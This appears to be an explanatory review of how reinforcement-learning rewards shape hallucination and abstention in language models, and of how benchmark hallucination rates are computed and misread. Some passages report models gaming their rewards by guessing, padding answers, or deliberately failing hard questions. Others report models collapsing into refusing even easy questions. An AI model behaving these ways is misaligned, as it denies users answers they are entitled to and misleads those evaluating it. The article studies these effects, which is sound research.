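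One common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times, then makes attempts that score above the average more likely in future and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and a model makes ten attempts at a hard problem. It guesses six times and abstains four times, and one guess happens to be right. The average score is 0.1, so the correct guess is 0.9 above average and each of the other nine attempts is 0.1 below. These differences add up to 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = +0.4 for the six guesses and −0.4 for the four abstentions. Training therefore shifts the model from abstaining to guessing, even though five of its six guesses were wrong.

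If every guess had been wrong, every attempt would have scored zero and this method would have had nothing to reinforce. The model learns to guess from problems it occasionally gets right.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Shi, Zhao and Song measured the effect in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer.

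Many of the test questions were ordinary maths problems with a crucial detail missing. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single solution, since 7, 21 and 37 all fit. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers on the board and answered 37.

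Standard training made all four models refuse less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell outside maths, on factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues call this decline the "hallucination tax" of this kind of training.

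To reverse the effect, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The same Qwen model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on school maths problems was 85%, down from 90% with standard training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on unanswerable maths problems until such problems made up 30% of the training data.

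The comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the loss of refusals, because changing the reward criteria restored most of them. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations in general. Nobody can answer a question with missing information, whereas most hallucinations concern facts that somebody knows but the model doesn't. Shi and colleagues checked for excessive caution only on maths problems, so they didn't test whether a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions had also started to refuse answerable ones.

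Ravikumar describes two similar findings. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school maths problems made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, across 20 sets of questions. That average comes from only two pairs of models, but together with the results on aliens, it suggests that models can carry a habit of always answering well beyond the problems they learned it from.

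### Do leaderboards shape how developers train models?

It is harder to show that leaderboards have the same effect. Ravikumar distinguishes three points where incentives can act: the training reward, the choice of which model to release, and product decisions. Benchmark scores mainly affect which model is released. They become part of the training reward only when developers train on benchmark problems, as they do with GSM8K.

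In its summary for general readers, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues add that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores whenever they choose data, designs and algorithms. This is plausible, and three of the four *Nature* authors worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know. But they don't document any case of a developer rejecting a method for reducing hallucinations because it lowered accuracy. Their experiment shows what a developer who cared only about accuracy would do.

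Developers evidently care about more than accuracy scores. Ravikumar reproduces SimpleQA results from 2024 in which GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%, and Claude 3 Haiku 75%. All three were ranked on much the same leaderboards, so accuracy scoring can't explain the differences between them. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

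Ravikumar claims that benchmarks must be reformed, and considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention without such reform, by training models for honesty. He accepts that this training helps when a model has low confidence in its answer, but conjectures that it does not help when the model is confident and wrong. He says he would give up his claim if such training brought errors on a suitable abstention test below 10%.

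But scoring reform might not help with those cases either. A model with 95% confidence in a wrong answer will give it even when the penalty is 9. Penalties discourage low-confidence guesses, and the negative scores in the *Nature* experiment show that many wrong answers are not low-confidence guesses.

Rewarding only correct answers seems to cause guessing, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. Leaderboards probably add to the pressure, but some developers have resisted it.

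### Would people use a model that often abstains?

Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon it. If he is right, developers would have a commercial reason to keep models guessing no matter how benchmarks scored them.

Some evidence on preference training supports him. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, users became more satisfied as the assistant made more false claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure date may never learn that the answer was wrong, but will notice at once if the chatbot declines to answer.

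The 30% figure may overstate how often a more careful model would have to abstain in ordinary use. With the consistency check, GPT-5 left about 44% of SimpleQA unanswered, but most people rarely ask about facts as obscure as Santa Anna's vice presidency. A good model should know the answers to everyday questions more often, and when it doesn't, it can search the web or offer a labelled guess. OpenAI was also willing to release GPT-5-mini, which declines to answer most SimpleQA questions, though the benchmark figures don't show how users reacted to those abstentions.

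Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. People rarely specify how confident they want a model to be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states a penalty and still guess when it doesn't, which is nearly always. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models treat errors as worse than abstentions but don't specify how much worse.

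One solution is for the company that deploys the model to state the confidence threshold. The preprint suggests putting it in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A hospital could then require 95% confidence before the model answers, while a quiz app could set no minimum. For a general chatbot, the developer would still have to pick a default or train the model to judge the stakes from context. Kalai and colleagues note that tests without a stated rubric could measure that judgement if their hidden penalties matched the harm an error would do.

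### Has the scoring changed?

Several newer tests take abstention into account. Ravikumar lists AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, and the FACTS leaderboard, which reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

These are mostly additions, though, and Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the main benchmarks. As of September 2026, Ravikumar reports that the dominant benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. His examples date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of which tests developers now care about most. But he also notes that earlier efforts to measure calibration and abstention did not change how the main leaderboards rank models. Announcements often give only a single accuracy figure even for SimpleQA,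 which records abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example.

Penalizing wrong answers can also produce odd rankings. When Ravikumar rescored the 2024 SimpleQA results with a penalty of 1, the most accurate of the eight models, OpenAI's o1-preview, stayed in first place. With a penalty of 2, it fell to fifth, and first place went to Claude 3 Sonnet, which had answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten all eight models at either penalty. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, along with each model's abstention rate, so that readers can choose the penalty that suits their use.

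Training rewards are easier to change than leaderboards because a developer can change them without anyone else's agreement. But a penalty that works well for scoring a finished model can work badly in training. Che and colleagues show that under some conditions, using it as a reward teaches a model to refuse everything.

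## What happens when training rewards admitting ignorance?

If rewarding only correct answers makes models guess, changing only the reward should make them guess less. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models usually give far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Under some conditions, they stop answering altogether.

### Three scores instead of two

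*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a correctness reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

Suppose a model attempts a question four times, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the correctness reward, all four attempts score −1, so none is above the group's average and the model learns nothing. Under the three-level reward, the average is −0.75, which puts the abstention 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The training method, GRPO, then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation (0.43 here), giving +1.73 for the abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer. As a result, the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions.

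If two attempts are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is +0.25. The abstention scores 0, which is now below average, so it becomes less likely. In general, this reward makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely when the reverse is true. That matches the 50% confidence threshold for a penalty of 1.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three question sets not used in training. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B across all four sets.

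| Setting and reward | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, correctness reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Without documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents, correctness reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Without documents, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

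The correctness reward nearly eliminated abstention in both settings. With documents, switching to the three-level reward lowered the share of wrong answers by about 29 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 8, but the model still answered more questions correctly than it had before training. Results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which is an even better test of the explanation. A higher reward raises the chance of being right that a model needs before answering is worthwhile. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with documents:

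| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the reward for abstaining increased, wrong answers fell and abstentions rose, as the theory predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by about 1 point. The next increase lost far more correct answers for each wrong answer it removed.

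The model trained with the three-level reward also tended to abstain when it should. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the correctness reward was wrong nearly every time.

This training did not make the model overcautious on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It abstained on only 2.7% of them, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to answer "I don't know" to CRAG questions it had failed 256 times in a row, it abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems.

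The effect was smaller in the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B. The share of questions it got wrong fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy was almost unchanged at about 51%. For comparison, GPT-5 got 28.3% of the same questions wrong and about 65% right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving someone else to decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the following reward:

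reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the stated confidence is 90%, and 0.01 if it is 10%.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out to

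*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating confidence accurately maximizes the expected reward for a given answer. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model earns no extra reward by sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

The result depends on how the reward balances correct answers against accurate statements of confidence. Without the correctness term, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model without that term, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

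They also tried keeping the correctness term but doubling the weight of the Brier score. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model earns more reward by failing hard questions on purpose. On one set of questions, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

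Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table gives accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on HotpotQA and six tests not used in this training.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | Calibration error, unfamiliar tests |
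|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The added reward term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The improvement came mainly from the reward, since prompting the model trained for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points.

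Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar tests, where the error was still large, at 21 points. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. The model always answers, so stating its confidence prevents a hallucination only if someone withholds or flags its low-confidence answers.

### Checking replies against web pages

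Both of these methods need questions with known answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to work on the open-ended requests people send to chatbots as well. They collected up to ten relevant web pages for each real request they used. During training, a second model compared each reply with passages from those pages. The reply scored 0 if anything in it contradicted the passages and 1 otherwise.

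"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always scores 1. If only the reward mattered, the safest policy would be to always abstain. The model keeps answering because training also penalises it for moving too far from its starting point, as in preference training. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so in the ideal case both become more likely by the same factor, and wrong answers become less likely. A model that answered a question correctly 40% of the time, answered wrongly 50% and abstained 10% would move towards answering correctly 80% of the time and abstaining 20%. Real models fall short of this because they often fail to distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones.

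Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Before training, it abstained on about 8% of the questions and got 71.2% wrong. After training, it abstained on 55.2% and got 26.8% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but most of its answers were still wrong.

Correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18% because the model declined to answer a few questions it would have got right. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so it had not lost any knowledge.

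The reward also worked on longer replies. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The average score on ten tests of general ability, including maths, coding and following instructions, was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after.

A more gradual reward did worse than the all-or-nothing one. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the web pages supported, the model learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace details with safe generalities. Its score on a test of open-ended chat fell from 54.7 to 42.2. But the all-or-nothing reward also led to very short, uninformative replies if the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak.

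### How a model learns to answer nothing

The three-level reward can fail much more severely. In one test, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model then got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and essentially none right, and abstained on the rest. The checker presumably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

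Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this can happen even when a capable language model marks the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, like the first example in this section. Every such group pushes the model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to learn which questions it can answer.

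If the model starts to abstain on every attempt, every attempt scores 0, which is also the group's average, so learning stops. The model no longer tries to answer, so it can't discover that answering sometimes scores above 0. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In their runs with the smallest batches of training questions, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. In their main comparison, Qwen2.5 7B ended up abstaining on 83.0% of Natural Questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

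One might expect the penalty for moving away from the starting model to pull it back. Che and colleagues show why it may not. If *a* is the probability that the model answers, both the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty are multiplied by

*a*(1 − *a*)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The pull also grows as the model moves further from its starting point, but far too slowly to offset the drop in this factor. Both forces therefore weaken as the model stops answering.

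In their analysis, collapse also requires that answering every question would lose points on average, and that the model uses a shared internal signal to decide whether to answer different questions. Training it to abstain on hard questions then makes it abstain on easy ones too. If a model could adjust its response to each question separately, it would learn the correct threshold.

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a mix of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to less than 1%, although it was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run and left the rest of the training unchanged, the model kept answering the easy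 ones.

A developer could easily miss that a model is learning to stop answering during training. A model that answers everything starts with a negative average reward, which rises towards zero as the model declines more questions, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. This was a single run, so it is hard to know how typical the recovery is. Che and colleagues also designed the mixture of questions to meet their conditions for collapse, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is real but not how often it would occur in ordinary training. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data made answering worthwhile. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG fit this explanation, since before training the model already got slightly more questions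 right than wrong when given documents.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. If at least one attempt is correct, correct answers score +1 and everything else scores −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1.

They also split training into two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use an ordinary correctness reward, which encourages the model to explore what it can answer. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, an unfamiliar set of biomedical questions.

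| Reward | Correct, Natural Questions | Wrong, Natural Questions | Correct, BioASQ | Wrong, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Three-level | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

The new method recovered some of the correct answers lost under the three-level reward, but also produced more errors. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was still 13.6 points below that of the correctness reward.

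The extra errors are to be expected, because this rule penalizes abstaining if even one guess happens to be right. If each of eight attempts has only a 10% chance of being right, there is still a 57% chance that at least one will be, and abstentions will then score −1. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual version, in which the reward for abstaining depends on how many of the other answers are right and how many are wrong. With the default settings, abstaining earns about +0.44 if the group also contains three wrong answers and no right ones, and about −0.44 if it contains three right answers and no wrong ones.

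The opposite problem arose when Gao and colleagues used only the correctness reward in the first stage, and the model stopped abstaining completely. The second stage couldn't restore abstention because the model never answered "I don't know", so training had no such answers to reward.

Che and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by removing abstention from training. Their model always gives an answer and a confidence estimate, and a rule applied after training withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The method resembles that of Damani and colleagues but gives correctness twice as much weight. Because the model never stops answering, the reward signal can't disappear. On the mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this method raised its accuracy from 43% to 69% and improved its calibration. But Che and colleagues read the confidence from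 the model's internal activity, so they did not test whether it could report the same confidence in words.

### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues wanted models to adapt to whatever penalty a question states. A fixed reward can't teach this. In an earlier attempt to train with varying thresholds, the model made about as many errors whatever threshold the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

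In the example with three wrong answers and one abstention, the final values were −0.58 and +1.73. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 makes both the differences from the average and the standard deviation nine times larger, so the final values stay the same. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with at least one correct answer, one wrong answer and one abstention, and such groups were rare. The model therefore had almost no way to learn that a 90% threshold calls for more caution than a 50% one.

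He and colleagues therefore subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. This creates a new problem, because a threshold of 99% requires a penalty of 99 points, and questions with such large penalties would dominate training. To control this, they scale the rewards for a threshold *t* as follows:

- correct answer: (1 − *t*)^*b*
- wrong answer: −*t*(1 − *t*)^(*b* − 1)
- abstention: 0

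*b* rises from 0 to 1 during training. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9 at the start. By the end, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio stays the same, so throughout training the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and HotpotQA, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. The training did little harm to general ability. When the models had to answer every question, their average accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of models trained only for correctness.

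The method did much less for obscure facts. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, the larger model answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 points, about the same as after correctness-only training. The model gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more often, but it was hardly any better at identifying the few questions it could answer. Training on maths and on questions with supporting text may not teach a model to judge how reliably it recalls isolated facts.

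### Do developers use these rewards in their most advanced models?

Large developers are at least studying rewards for admitting ignorance. Most of the TruthRL team worked at Meta, and He and colleagues' work came from ByteDance. But both teams trained open models, so their experiments don't show how either company trains its most advanced ones. GPT-5-mini's tendency to decline SimpleQA questions is consistent with a penalty for wrong answers, though OpenAI could also have produced it by fine-tuning on examples of abstaining.

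A developer that used the simplest three-level reward to train a model on very hard questions would risk teaching it to answer nothing. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of more than 36 leading public models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience, which scores answers this way. If those models answer whenever their confidence passes some cut-off, training them on similar questions with the same scoring would initially push them towards declining every question. Mixing in enough questions that the model can answer should reduce this risk, because answering would then earn a positive reward on average.

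## How are error rates measured, and why do the published figures disagree?

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, has a hallucination rate of 3.3% or 88%, depending on the test. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, takes the lower figure from the software company Vectara's leaderboard. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the higher one, from the AA-Omniscience test. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

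Vectara gives a model a document to summarise and counts the summaries that contain something the document doesn't support. AA-Omniscience tests a model on hard factual questions without letting it look up the answers. Its 88% figure leaves out every question the model got right. Both figures could be accurate. Any reported rate depends on which questions the model has to answer, what total the tester divides the errors by, whether the model can search the web, and who marks the answers.

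### Short questions with one right answer

For SimpleQA, OpenAI's question writers tried to write questions with a single answer that wouldn't change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of several OpenAI models got it wrong. A second person then had to reach the same answer independently. Even so, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed.

A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Besides accuracy, OpenAI reports the share of attempted questions that the model got right. By that measure, GPT-5-mini (43%) did much better than o4-mini (21%). OpenAI also combines this share with accuracy in an F-score:

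F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

That gives GPT-5-mini 23% and o4-mini 21%, which reverses their order on accuracy.

PersonQA, another OpenAI test, consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI publishes accuracy and hallucination rates for its own models but keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't check the marking or test other companies' models on the same questions.

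Short questions are easy to grade. They test both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't, but they aren't typical of what most people ask.

AA-Omniscience covers more practical subjects. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

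The models have no search or other tools, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those groups, in that order, then:

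- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score applies the penalty of 1 from the earlier examples to a whole test. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. They suggest a later version could deduct only half a point for an error.

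### Wrong answers out of what total?

The hallucination rate in those formulas is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, but news reports often present it as a share of all questions.

In December 2026, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, belonged to Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting. It had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12 answers in 100 were wrong. The model failed to get 21 questions in 100 right, and 12 is about 57% of 21, so its conditional hallucination rate was about 57%. (The published scores are whole numbers, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

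Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest conditional rate, 4%, at its medium effort setting. Its error share at that setting is at most 4%, and would be that high only if it got nothing right. For the high setting, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives an accuracy of 58% and a conditional rate of 11%. The error share is therefore 11% of the 42% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 4.6% of all questions. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the series, gives about 2%.

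| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude's conditional rate is about five times Carbon's, and its error share is about two and a half times Carbon's. But Claude also answers 21 more questions in 100 correctly, so it is the better choice if wrong answers carry no penalty. Carbon is better only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly three times the credit for a right one.

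The error share estimates how often the model will give a false answer to questions like these. The conditional rate describes how the model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given needs a third figure, the share of given answers that are wrong. Excluding partial answers, that is about 13% for Claude and 7% for Carbon.

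The conditional rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 70 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 18. Its conditional rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to nine of the questions it had declined, it gets 79 right and still gets 12 wrong, but its conditional rate rises to 12 out of 21, or 57%.

This affects rankings because Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the conditional rate. In the example, the model would gain 0.90 points for answering nine more questions correctly and lose 0.86 for its higher conditional rate, a net gain of only 0.04 points.

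A model can also get a very low conditional rate while answering few questions correctly, if it declines nearly all the others. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which still used the original questions. Its rate was 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

Voss reports that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which most readers would mistakenly take to mean about 4 false answers in every 100. Adding a model's hallucination rate to its accuracy is a quick way to catch this mistake. Jackson and colleagues give GPT-5 at high effort an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to 120%, so they can't be shares of the same questions. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of the questions.

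### Summaries and long answers

Vectara's test is closer to the earnings report example, in which the model had the correct information and contradicted it. Vectara asks the model to summarise a document using only the facts in it. A smaller model that Vectara trained for this purpose then checks whether the document supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check. The rate excludes documents the model declines to summarise, which Vectara reports separately.

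A model can get a low error rate on this test without knowing anything about the subject. A summary passes if it repeats a mistake in the document, and it can fail if it adds a true fact from the model's training data. Summary length also affects the rate, so a model could do well by copying a few sentences word for word. The test is useful to a business that wants summaries of its own files, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot will invent a fact such as someone's birthday.

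For longer answers, researchers often count claims. FActScore, a test from 2023, uses a language model to break a biography into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" might become three or four claims, depending on how the model splits it.

The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. For the twenty-claim answers in the earlier example, it is 5% per claim but 64% per answer. A model can also lower its rate per claim by padding its answers with safe statements, as happened when Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported. Reporting the number of correct claims as well shows whether a model has lowered its rate by leaving out useful information.

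### Search, settings and marking

When a model can search the web, SimpleQA tests whether it can find a relevant page and read it correctly. This is reasonable to test, since many chatbots search by default, but the scores aren't comparable with those obtained without search. SimpleQA's questions and answers are also online, so a model with search may find the test itself.

Small differences in the instructions can matter just as much. GPT-5-mini's error share on SimpleQA more than tripled when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, also affects error rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's conditional rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the model has no single hallucination rate even on one test.

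People can mark a few hundred answers, but a leaderboard with dozens of models and thousands of questions needs an automatic marker. Jackson and colleagues compared several models' marking with human marking and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with people most closely. Their marking instructions contain some oddities. If the reference answer is "100 million", "100.2 million" is correct, but if it is 28, "28.1 million" is only partially correct. In an example about a person's height, the instructions accept 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73.

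The instructions also have to define what counts as an abstention. In one example, the question is who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. The reply is an admission of not knowing, followed by two possible names, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet. Under the instructions, the marker should record the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is the correct answer. Other markers might count the reply as wrong or right, depending on how strict they are.

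Other tests treat refusals differently. An ordinary accuracy test counts them as failures, SimpleQA's share of correct attempts leaves them out, and AA-Omniscience's conditional rate includes them in the denominator. Tests can also treat partial answers differently. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate as errors divided by errors plus refusals and doesn't mention partial answers. It gives Claude 4.5 Haiku a rate of 28% in one place and 26% in another. Jackson and colleagues include partial answers in the denominator and report 26%. Six partial answers per 100 questions would be enough to explain the difference, though it may just be a typing error.

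Marking errors distort the results most for models with the lowest error rates. Suppose the marker wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, this would account for about 1.6 of the 12 errors measured per 100 questions. For Gemini 4 Argon, it would account for about 1 of the 2 errors measured, so nearly half of its apparent hallucinations would be marking mistakes.

### Why old and new scores may not be comparable

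Test designers usually want questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. SimpleQA selected its questions this way, and Jackson and colleagues tried theirs on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. This selection makes later models look better than they are.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. Both get 550 right, each gets another 150 that the other misses, and neither can answer the last 150. The test designer keeps only the 300 questions that model A got wrong. Model A then scores 0% on the test and model B scores 50%, even though they answered equally many of the original questions correctly. If model B came out a year later, the test would appear to show rapid progress. Actual filters are looser, so the effect should be smaller, but it always works against the models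 used in the filtering. Filtering also explains some alarming headlines. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark, it announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This was true of the benchmark's questions, which were selected for their difficulty.

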